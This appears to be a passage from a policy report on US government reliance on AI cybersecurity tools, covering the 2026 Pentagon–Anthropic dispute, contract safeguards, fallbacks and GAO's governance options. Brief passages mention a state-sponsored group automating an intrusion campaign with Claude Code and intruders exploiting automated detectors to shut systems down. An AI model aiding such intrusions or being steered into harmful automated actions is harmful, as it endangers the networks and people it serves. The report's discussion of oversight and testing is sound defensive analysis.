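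Because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court blocked the government's actions in March and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. The court left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the supply chain risk designation under the other law, and upheld it by 2 to 1 on September 25. The majority found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continued use of Claude a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

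On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts after the April decision, but civilian agencies could use Claude, and defense contractors could use it for work outside Pentagon contracts.

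### Hours for some agencies, months for others

Civilian agencies moved fastest. Eight agencies, including Treasury, State and Energy, ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours of the president's post. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI service. DHS leadership told staff to block Anthropic's tools for everyone in the department, which includes CISA. A security team there would have had a few days at most to find a replacement.

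The Pentagon's own deadline moved several times, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026):

| Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | August 27 |
| Chief information officer's memo, March 6 | September 2 |
| Replacement memo, April 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's memo to contractors, July 9 | September 1, with a list of all uses due by August 1 |

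CBS News reported that the March memo covered several kinds of systems, including those for cyber warfare. It allowed exemptions only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21, so its units lost seven weeks of the time allowed by the April memo. A contractor that first heard from the laboratory's July memo had 23 days to list every use of Anthropic's products. Making that list was hard because software companies build on each other's products, and a customer may not know which model an application calls. A firm could remove Claude from its programmers' computers and still be using it through a code scanner bought from another company.

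Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that users of the Maven targeting system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation, so he had a reason to present the change as a success. The Pentagon has not published error rates from before and after the move, so outsiders cannot tell whether any security tool began to miss more intrusions or flaws.

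### The June export restriction

The Commerce Department's export controls of June 12, 2026, applied to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to both, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), so Americans lost access too. An export rule can have this effect if a supplier cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign.

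The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The restriction had lasted 18 days, and the department never explained it, according to Zafar (2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). It is unclear whether federal security teams kept their access during those days.

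A team that scanned its code every week with Fable 5 would have missed two or three scans while it was unavailable. The team could probably have gone back to an older Anthropic model, since the controls covered only the two newest. If it had instead started the 30-day verification of a new model on June 12, it would have finished on July 12, eleven days after access to Fable 5 began to return.

### What a contract could have changed

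| | Pentagon dispute | Export restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | All of Anthropic's | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Notice | Hours or days at many civilian agencies; about seven months at the Pentagon | Apparently none |
| Duration | Four weeks for civilian agencies, until the March injunction; still in force at the Pentagon | 18 days |
| Possible loss for a security team | Every tool built on Claude, including those inside contractors' products | Tools that needed the newest models |
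| Most useful contract terms | A list of every model in the product; help with the move | A tested alternative model; no fees while the tool is unavailable |

A stricter contract with the seller could not have preserved access in either case, because the government had ordered the cut-off. The government's standard terms for commercial purchases have long excused a contractor that fails to perform because of an act of the government. The GSA AI clause was not yet in force, and its notice periods would not have bound the president or the Commerce Department.

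Contract terms could still have shortened the disruption. If contracts had required every seller to name its own and its subcontractors' base models and hosts, contractors could have answered the Air Force from their files. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but an agency should have that promise in writing before a dispute begins. Settling permitted uses at the time of purchase also helps. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" after Claude was already part of its systems, when a refusal was much more damaging to both sides.

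A company that builds a scanner on a model it rents from a developer can't guarantee that the model will stay available. The developer can retire it, change its terms or refuse certain uses, and the scanner's seller usually has no power to negotiate. In June, even Anthropic could not supply its own models to the public. A seller that guarantees availability is in practice promising compensation if the model is withdrawn. If an intrusion detector costs $10,000 a month and stops working for 18 days, the customer might get a refund of about $6,000, but its network will still have gone unmonitored. The seller can promise what it controls, such as prompt notice, a named alternative that already works in the product, and staff to help with the switch.

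### A second qualified supplier

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. In September, Michael called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". Both statements can be true, because a willing supplier is of little use until the agency has tested its product, authorized it and connected it to the right data.

The alternative also has to be independent of the original. Two scanners from different sellers would have stopped working together if both ran on Claude, and a second Anthropic model would not have helped the Pentagon. Even models from different developers may be restricted at about the same time. Two weeks after the export controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A somewhat less capable model may therefore be a safer standby than another company's newest one.

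If the agency pays per scan, a standby scanner costs little to buy but much more to keep verified. The estimate below uses the tests described earlier and assumes the scanner's base model changes twice a year. It leaves out the cost of writing seeded flaws, because the agency can use the same flaws to test both products.

| Work on the standby scanner | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Two attack exercises, each with two testers for ten days | 320 |
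| Checking 53 reports in each of two false-alarm tests | 44 |
| Running and scoring two seeded tests, and checking permissions | 80 |
| A one-hour regression test every week | 52 |
| Total | 496 |

At $100 an hour, this comes to about $50,000 a year. The agency could cut the cost to about $18,000 by postponing the attack exercises until it needed the standby, but would then have to limit the tool's permissions for the first two weeks of use. Even the smaller sum may be poor value for a code scanner that programmers can do without for a month, but the expense is easier to justify for a detector on a hospital network.

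### Tools that accept several base models

Some products let the seller or the agency choose among models from different companies. If one model becomes unavailable, they can switch to another and keep the same screens, data connections and reports. This disrupts the agency's staff far less than changing products, but it doesn't protect the agency if the seller goes out of business.

Prompts and filters are often tuned to one model, so the agency needs separate test results for each model it might use. The original security authorization should also cover all of these models, since FedRAMP would probably treat a later change of model supplier as a transformative change, which requires weeks of advance notice.

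The contract should allow a scanner to switch automatically only to a model the agency has already accepted, and should require immediate notice and a log entry for each switch. If a scanner silently moves to another model whenever the usual one is slow, the agency can no longer tell which test results apply.

### Open-weight models and escrow

No supplier can withdraw an open-weight model that the agency keeps on its own machines. It may find fewer flaws than the best rented models, but a standby only has to be better than what the agency would otherwise use during an outage, which might be a rule-based scanner or nothing.

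Holding a copy of a model does not protect an agency from a government ban on using it. Anthropic already had no access to the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon removed them anyway. An official could also ban an open-weight model because of where its developer is based.

Under an escrow agreement, a neutral company holds a copy of a product's source code and releases it to the agency that bought the product if, for example, the seller goes bankrupt. The seller of a scanner built on a rented model can deposit its own code, prompts and filters, but not the model, which belongs to someone else. After a release, the agency could connect the code to a different model, provided its staff had already tried building the product from the deposit.

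Model escrow would require the developer to deposit the model's parameters as well. Developers of leading models have good reasons to refuse, since a thief who copied the deposit would have the company's main product. The agency would also need suitable hardware and permission to run the model. Neither kind of escrow would have helped much in 2026, when the obstacle was a government order and no seller had failed. Source-code escrow is worth buying mainly when a small company makes the tool and the agency expects to use it for many years.

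### Exportable prompts and test suites

The cheapest remedy is for an agency to export its own material. For a scanner, that includes custom rules, settings, past findings and the reasons programmers gave for rejecting false alarms. Suppose programmers have rejected 300 alarms, and a replacement tool raises all of them again. Unless the agency has the old decisions in a format the new tool can read, the programmers would spend about 125 hours reviewing the alarms again, at 25 minutes each.

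Prompts are less portable, and sellers often treat their own as trade secrets. The agency should at least own the prompts its staff wrote. Test suites keep more of their value because the same seeded flaws can be used to test any model. An agency with a complete suite can start comparing replacements on the day it loses access.

### A rehearsed fallback

Every other remedy takes time to start, so an agency also needs a procedure for the first hours after access ends. Suppose a triage assistant turns 3,000 alarms a day into 150 cases. Without it, four analysts who each read 20 alarms an hour can read 640 in an eight-hour day. The other 2,360 go unread, and after 18 days the backlog is more than 42,000. The agency has to decide beforehand which alarms analysts will read first and which they will ignore.

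A rehearsal shows whether the procedure works. The agency could withhold the assistant from its analysts for one day, mix ten simulated intrusions into the ordinary alarms, and record how many the analysts find and how long they take. A separate group should keep watching the assistant's output so that real intrusions aren't missed. If the analysts find only three of the ten, the agency can change its rules or arrange for extra staff, then repeat the exercise. For an intrusion detector, the rehearsal should also check that the old rule-based system still has a valid license and current signatures, since nobody may have looked at it for a year.

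## What expert panels propose

A technology assessment that GAO published on November 20, 2026 lists seven measures for governing AI tools, starting with a fallback for critical security work. An agency can arrange a fallback by itself, but some of the other measures would need action from Congress, standards bodies or sellers. Experts largely agree that nobody can yet measure AI security tools well, but they disagree about whether governments should hold back the tools that act most independently in the meantime.

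### GAO's assessment

GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people from agencies, universities and companies, and held a multi-day meeting with experts from government, industry and academia. It took its policy goals partly from executive orders, federal laws and its own High Risk List, which covers government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste or failure. These methods can show what informed people know and worry about, but they can't measure any tool's error rate.

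GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends computer systems. Many benchmarks exist, but there is no agreed score that makes a tool good enough. A contracting officer can require a certificate under a federal standard when buying encryption software, but has to write the test when buying a code scanner.

The problems the experts raised mostly concerned generative AI and included cost, a shortage of AI skills, difficulty connecting the tools to existing systems, and frameworks that have not kept up with the technology. Several experts also named fragmented regulation and too little data sharing. GAO responded with 16 policy options under four goals: better guidance and practices, more research, control of AI tools throughout their lives, and a stronger workforce. The seven options under the third goal are the most relevant to buying and maintaining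 a tool.

### Seven options for governing a tool

Under GAO's fallback option, a rule-based tool or a manual procedure would take over critical functions if the AI became unavailable, failed, or produced results inconsistent with its intended use. An outage is obvious, but a detector can stop recognizing one kind of attack while appearing to work normally. A fallback therefore protects an agency from gradual decline only if someone tests the main tool regularly. Keeping a fallback ready also costs money, as the estimate for a standby scanner showed.

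Another option is to require a person to authorize consequential actions that an AI tool starts. This could stop a detector from cutting off a hospital's records because of a false alarm, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a detector proposes 200 actions a day and an analyst needs three minutes to judge each one, approvals take ten hours a day. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and people take leave. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An agency that imposes the rule without the staff may end up with analysts who approve everything.

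A risk-based approach to acquisition would put most of the scrutiny on tools that can do the most harm, so a small office could buy a low-risk code scanner quickly. OMB's "high-impact" category is a rough version of this. But a tool's risk can change after the purchase, for instance when an administrator turns on automatic blocking in a detector that used to send only alarms. ATARC's *Adopting an AI-Enhanced Risk-Based Approach for Cybersecurity Efficiency* (2026), from a nonprofit that brings federal technology officials and companies together, adds that risk is getting harder to define because existing frameworks were not made for autonomous or probabilistic systems. A buyer can avoid part of the problem by tying the level of scrutiny to the tool's permissions and repeating the review when they change.

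GAO's fourth option, validating a tool's output before and during deployment, is the easiest to adopt immediately. It works even when the agency can't see inside the model or doesn't know that the seller has replaced it. The workload is moderate, since checking 50 random findings a month would take about 21 hours at 25 minutes each. But these checks reveal only false alarms, so the agency still needs seeded flaws or simulated attacks to find what the tool misses.

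Agencies could also evaluate what a tool adds. Suppose a new scanner costs $300,000 a year more than the old one, including staff time, and leads to the repair of 20 additional severe flaws a year. Each extra repair costs $15,000, and managers can ask whether hiring programmers with the same money would have done more. The estimate depends on a sound comparison, and the audits of EINSTEIN and the government's monitoring program found little data for one.

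The sixth option is a senior role for managing the privacy risks of AI. Security tools read a lot of personal data. For example, a triage assistant investigating one suspicious login may collect months of an employee's activity and send it to a company's server. A senior official could limit what the tool collects before the agency signs the contract. However, most federal agencies already have a senior privacy official, so a separate AI post could add another approval without adding expertise.

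GAO's last and most restrictive option would keep autonomous, nondeterministic AI out of consequential functions until someone had certified it. An AI agent that disconnects servers by itself would need certification first, while a code scanner whose findings programmers review would probably be unaffected.

Certification gives buyers a specialist judgment that they can't easily produce alone and that every agency can reuse. But a certifier needs a standard, and GAO found that no accepted one exists. Timing is another obstacle. If certification took six months and the base model changed twice a year, each certificate would be issued at about the time its model was replaced. A certificate would last longer if it also covered a plan for changing the model, as the FDA allows for medical devices.

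The focus on nondeterministic AI is also questionable because it would leave out ordinary malware classifiers, such as the Cylance product that researchers bypassed. A deterministic tool is easier to test than one whose output varies, but it can be just as wrong, and an attacker who gets past it once can rely on the same method working again.

### More places to test

GAO lists expanding AI testing environments under its research goal. These can be closed copies of networks where testers launch attacks without endangering anyone. A small agency can't afford a realistic one, but a shared facility could spread the cost.

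Such a facility would also make certification more feasible. As with seeded flaws, a detector would have to handle about 3,000 varied harmless situations without a mistake to show that it wrongly disconnects a server in fewer than one in 1,000. No agency would try that on a working hospital network, but a facility with automated tests could.

A shared testing facility has weaknesses that an agency's private test doesn't. Sellers would learn what the facility's networks look like and tune their products to them, and a leak of its test cases would make the results unreliable for every agency at once. Agencies would still need a trial on their own networks, though probably a shorter one.

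### Certification first or deployment first

Those who favor rapid adoption point to how attackers already use AI. ThreatBeat's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets and automated 80% to 90% of the operation. ThreatBeat also quotes the US cyber strategy, in which the government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defense, provided that agencies do so securely.

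The best argument for speed comes from the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research, and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They point out that AI can reduce an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw and writing an exploit, to fewer and faster steps. It is much harder to do the same for defenders, who have to confirm alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. If an attack reaches another machine every two minutes, the attacker gains ten machines while an analyst takes 20 minutes to answer a request for approval. They expect that without AI defenses, critical systems will face automated attacks on a scale that people can't handle.

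England expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually. In Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the National Academies' announcement of the consultation, England says the central task is to shorten the dangerous period before then, partly by deploying better defenses sooner. A long wait for certificates would prolong that period by delaying deployment.

The same consultation also provides many of the reasons for caution. Generative models have no guaranteed behavior, and even expert users can't always predict or explain what they do. When an agent acts in several steps, an early mistake or manipulation can affect every later step. The National Academies also compare the present with the late 1990s, when organizations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Vulnerabilities from that period lasted for years, partly because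 few people could measure how safe a new system was, even though its functions were easy to see.

Several security bodies share this caution, though they don't necessarily want certificates. In May 2026, CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents. They warned that autonomous systems become more dangerous when organizations connect them to sensitive infrastructure, outside tools and internal permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, sees large gains in productivity and coordination from agents. But its 2026 comment to NIST, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, also warns the government against deploying them without considering the dangers.

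Even when attackers use AI, the right defense may not be an AI tool. GAO describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step. Turning on a second login step, which nobody needs to certify, would probably have stopped the attack.

For tools that act on their own, the dispute depends largely on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the share of a detector's proposed disconnections that are right, *L* the loss from making a correct one wait for approval, and *C* the cost of a wrong one. Acting at once is cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or:

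*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

For an office laptop, a wrong disconnection might waste $100 of an employee's time, while a delay during a real intrusion might cost $5,000. The detector should then act alone even if only 2% of its disconnections are right. For a hospital's records server, a wrong disconnection might cost $500,000 and a delay $200,000, so more than 71% of disconnections would have to be right. Few agencies could show that a detector is this accurate, since real attacks on any one server are rare.

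The formula also doesn't account for attackers who trigger the detector on purpose. The National Academies warn that attackers could exploit automated decisions. For example, an intruder who learned what makes a detector disconnect a hospital's records server could use it to shut the hospital down. Certification before autonomous use therefore makes sense for the few systems whose loss would be disastrous. For laptops, an agency can reasonably let the detector act without prior certification, limit how many machines it may disconnect in an hour, and have an analyst review its decisions the next morning.

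### Proposals from research institutes and a survey

*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls for keeping the option of human control. This is milder than GAO's option, which requires a person to authorize consequential actions. Under the milder rule, a detector could isolate a laptop immediately as long as an analyst could reverse the decision later, so an agency would need far fewer people on the night shift.

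CSET also proposes funding for provable security, which uses mathematics to rule out certain flaws in a program, and for live patching, which repairs software while it runs. Either would make an agency less dependent on detectors that might miss an attack.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will vary by tool, and that governments can measure and influence the balance. This argument weighs against a single rule for all AI security tools. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls for public funding for those least able to protect themselves, including open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. Such organizations would gain little from the certification of products they can't afford to run.

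| Subject | GAO's options | Related proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A person authorizes consequential actions | CSET: keep the option of human control |
| Evaluation | More testing environments; validation before and during use | CSET: standards for security and reliability. *Tipping the Scales*: stronger evaluation of AI's cyber capabilities |
| Emergencies | A fallback for critical functions | CSET: practice for emergencies that AI causes |
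| Ordinary security | Better use of fundamental practices | National Academies: a higher baseline across society |

More than eight in ten experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) thought AI would "very likely" improve the defensive tasks the survey covered, including finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But 57% said AI was helping attackers more in the near term, and respondents strongly doubted that current systems could act independently. Many considered invented answers an inherent flaw of AI models, which makes detailed human checking necessary. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026) also treats human oversight and judgment as a condition for effective AI defense.

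These answers are consistent if respondents expect AI to help analysts more than it replaces them. They don't help a buyer much with the staffing problem at the Department of Agriculture, which lacks the people who would do the checking.

### What agreement among experts can establish

The National Academies reported in June 2026 that no widely accepted frameworks existed for evaluating AI's cyber abilities, and GAO reached almost the same conclusion five months later. Expert agreement is good evidence here because people who work in the field would know if it had an accepted standard.

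Expert panels' opinions are limited evidence about how well the tools perform or whether certification would prevent intrusions, because few people have the data to answer either question. Panels also draw on the same research and often the same specialists, so two panels that agree may share a mistake. A survey in which 80% of experts expect better detection doesn't show whether the detector an agency is considering will find 40% of attacks or 90%.

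GAO calls its 16 options a menu of alternatives and doesn't claim that the list is complete. It addresses them to legislatures, agencies, standards organizations and companies. In an ordinary audit, GAO directs each recommendation to a particular agency and tracks what the agency does, as it did with its nine recommendations on EINSTEIN. Certification, however, would require one party to write the standard, another to run the tests, and perhaps Congress to pay for both. Choosing among the options also means deciding how much risk to accept from attackers and how much from the tools, which is a decision for officials who answer to the public. The National Academies' consultation also makes no formal recommendations.

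Contracting officers do not have to follow any of the options, but they can adopt several on their own. In an order for an intrusion detector, for example, an officer can already specify which actions require a person's approval, give the agency the right to validate the output every month, and require the seller to help rehearse the fallback.
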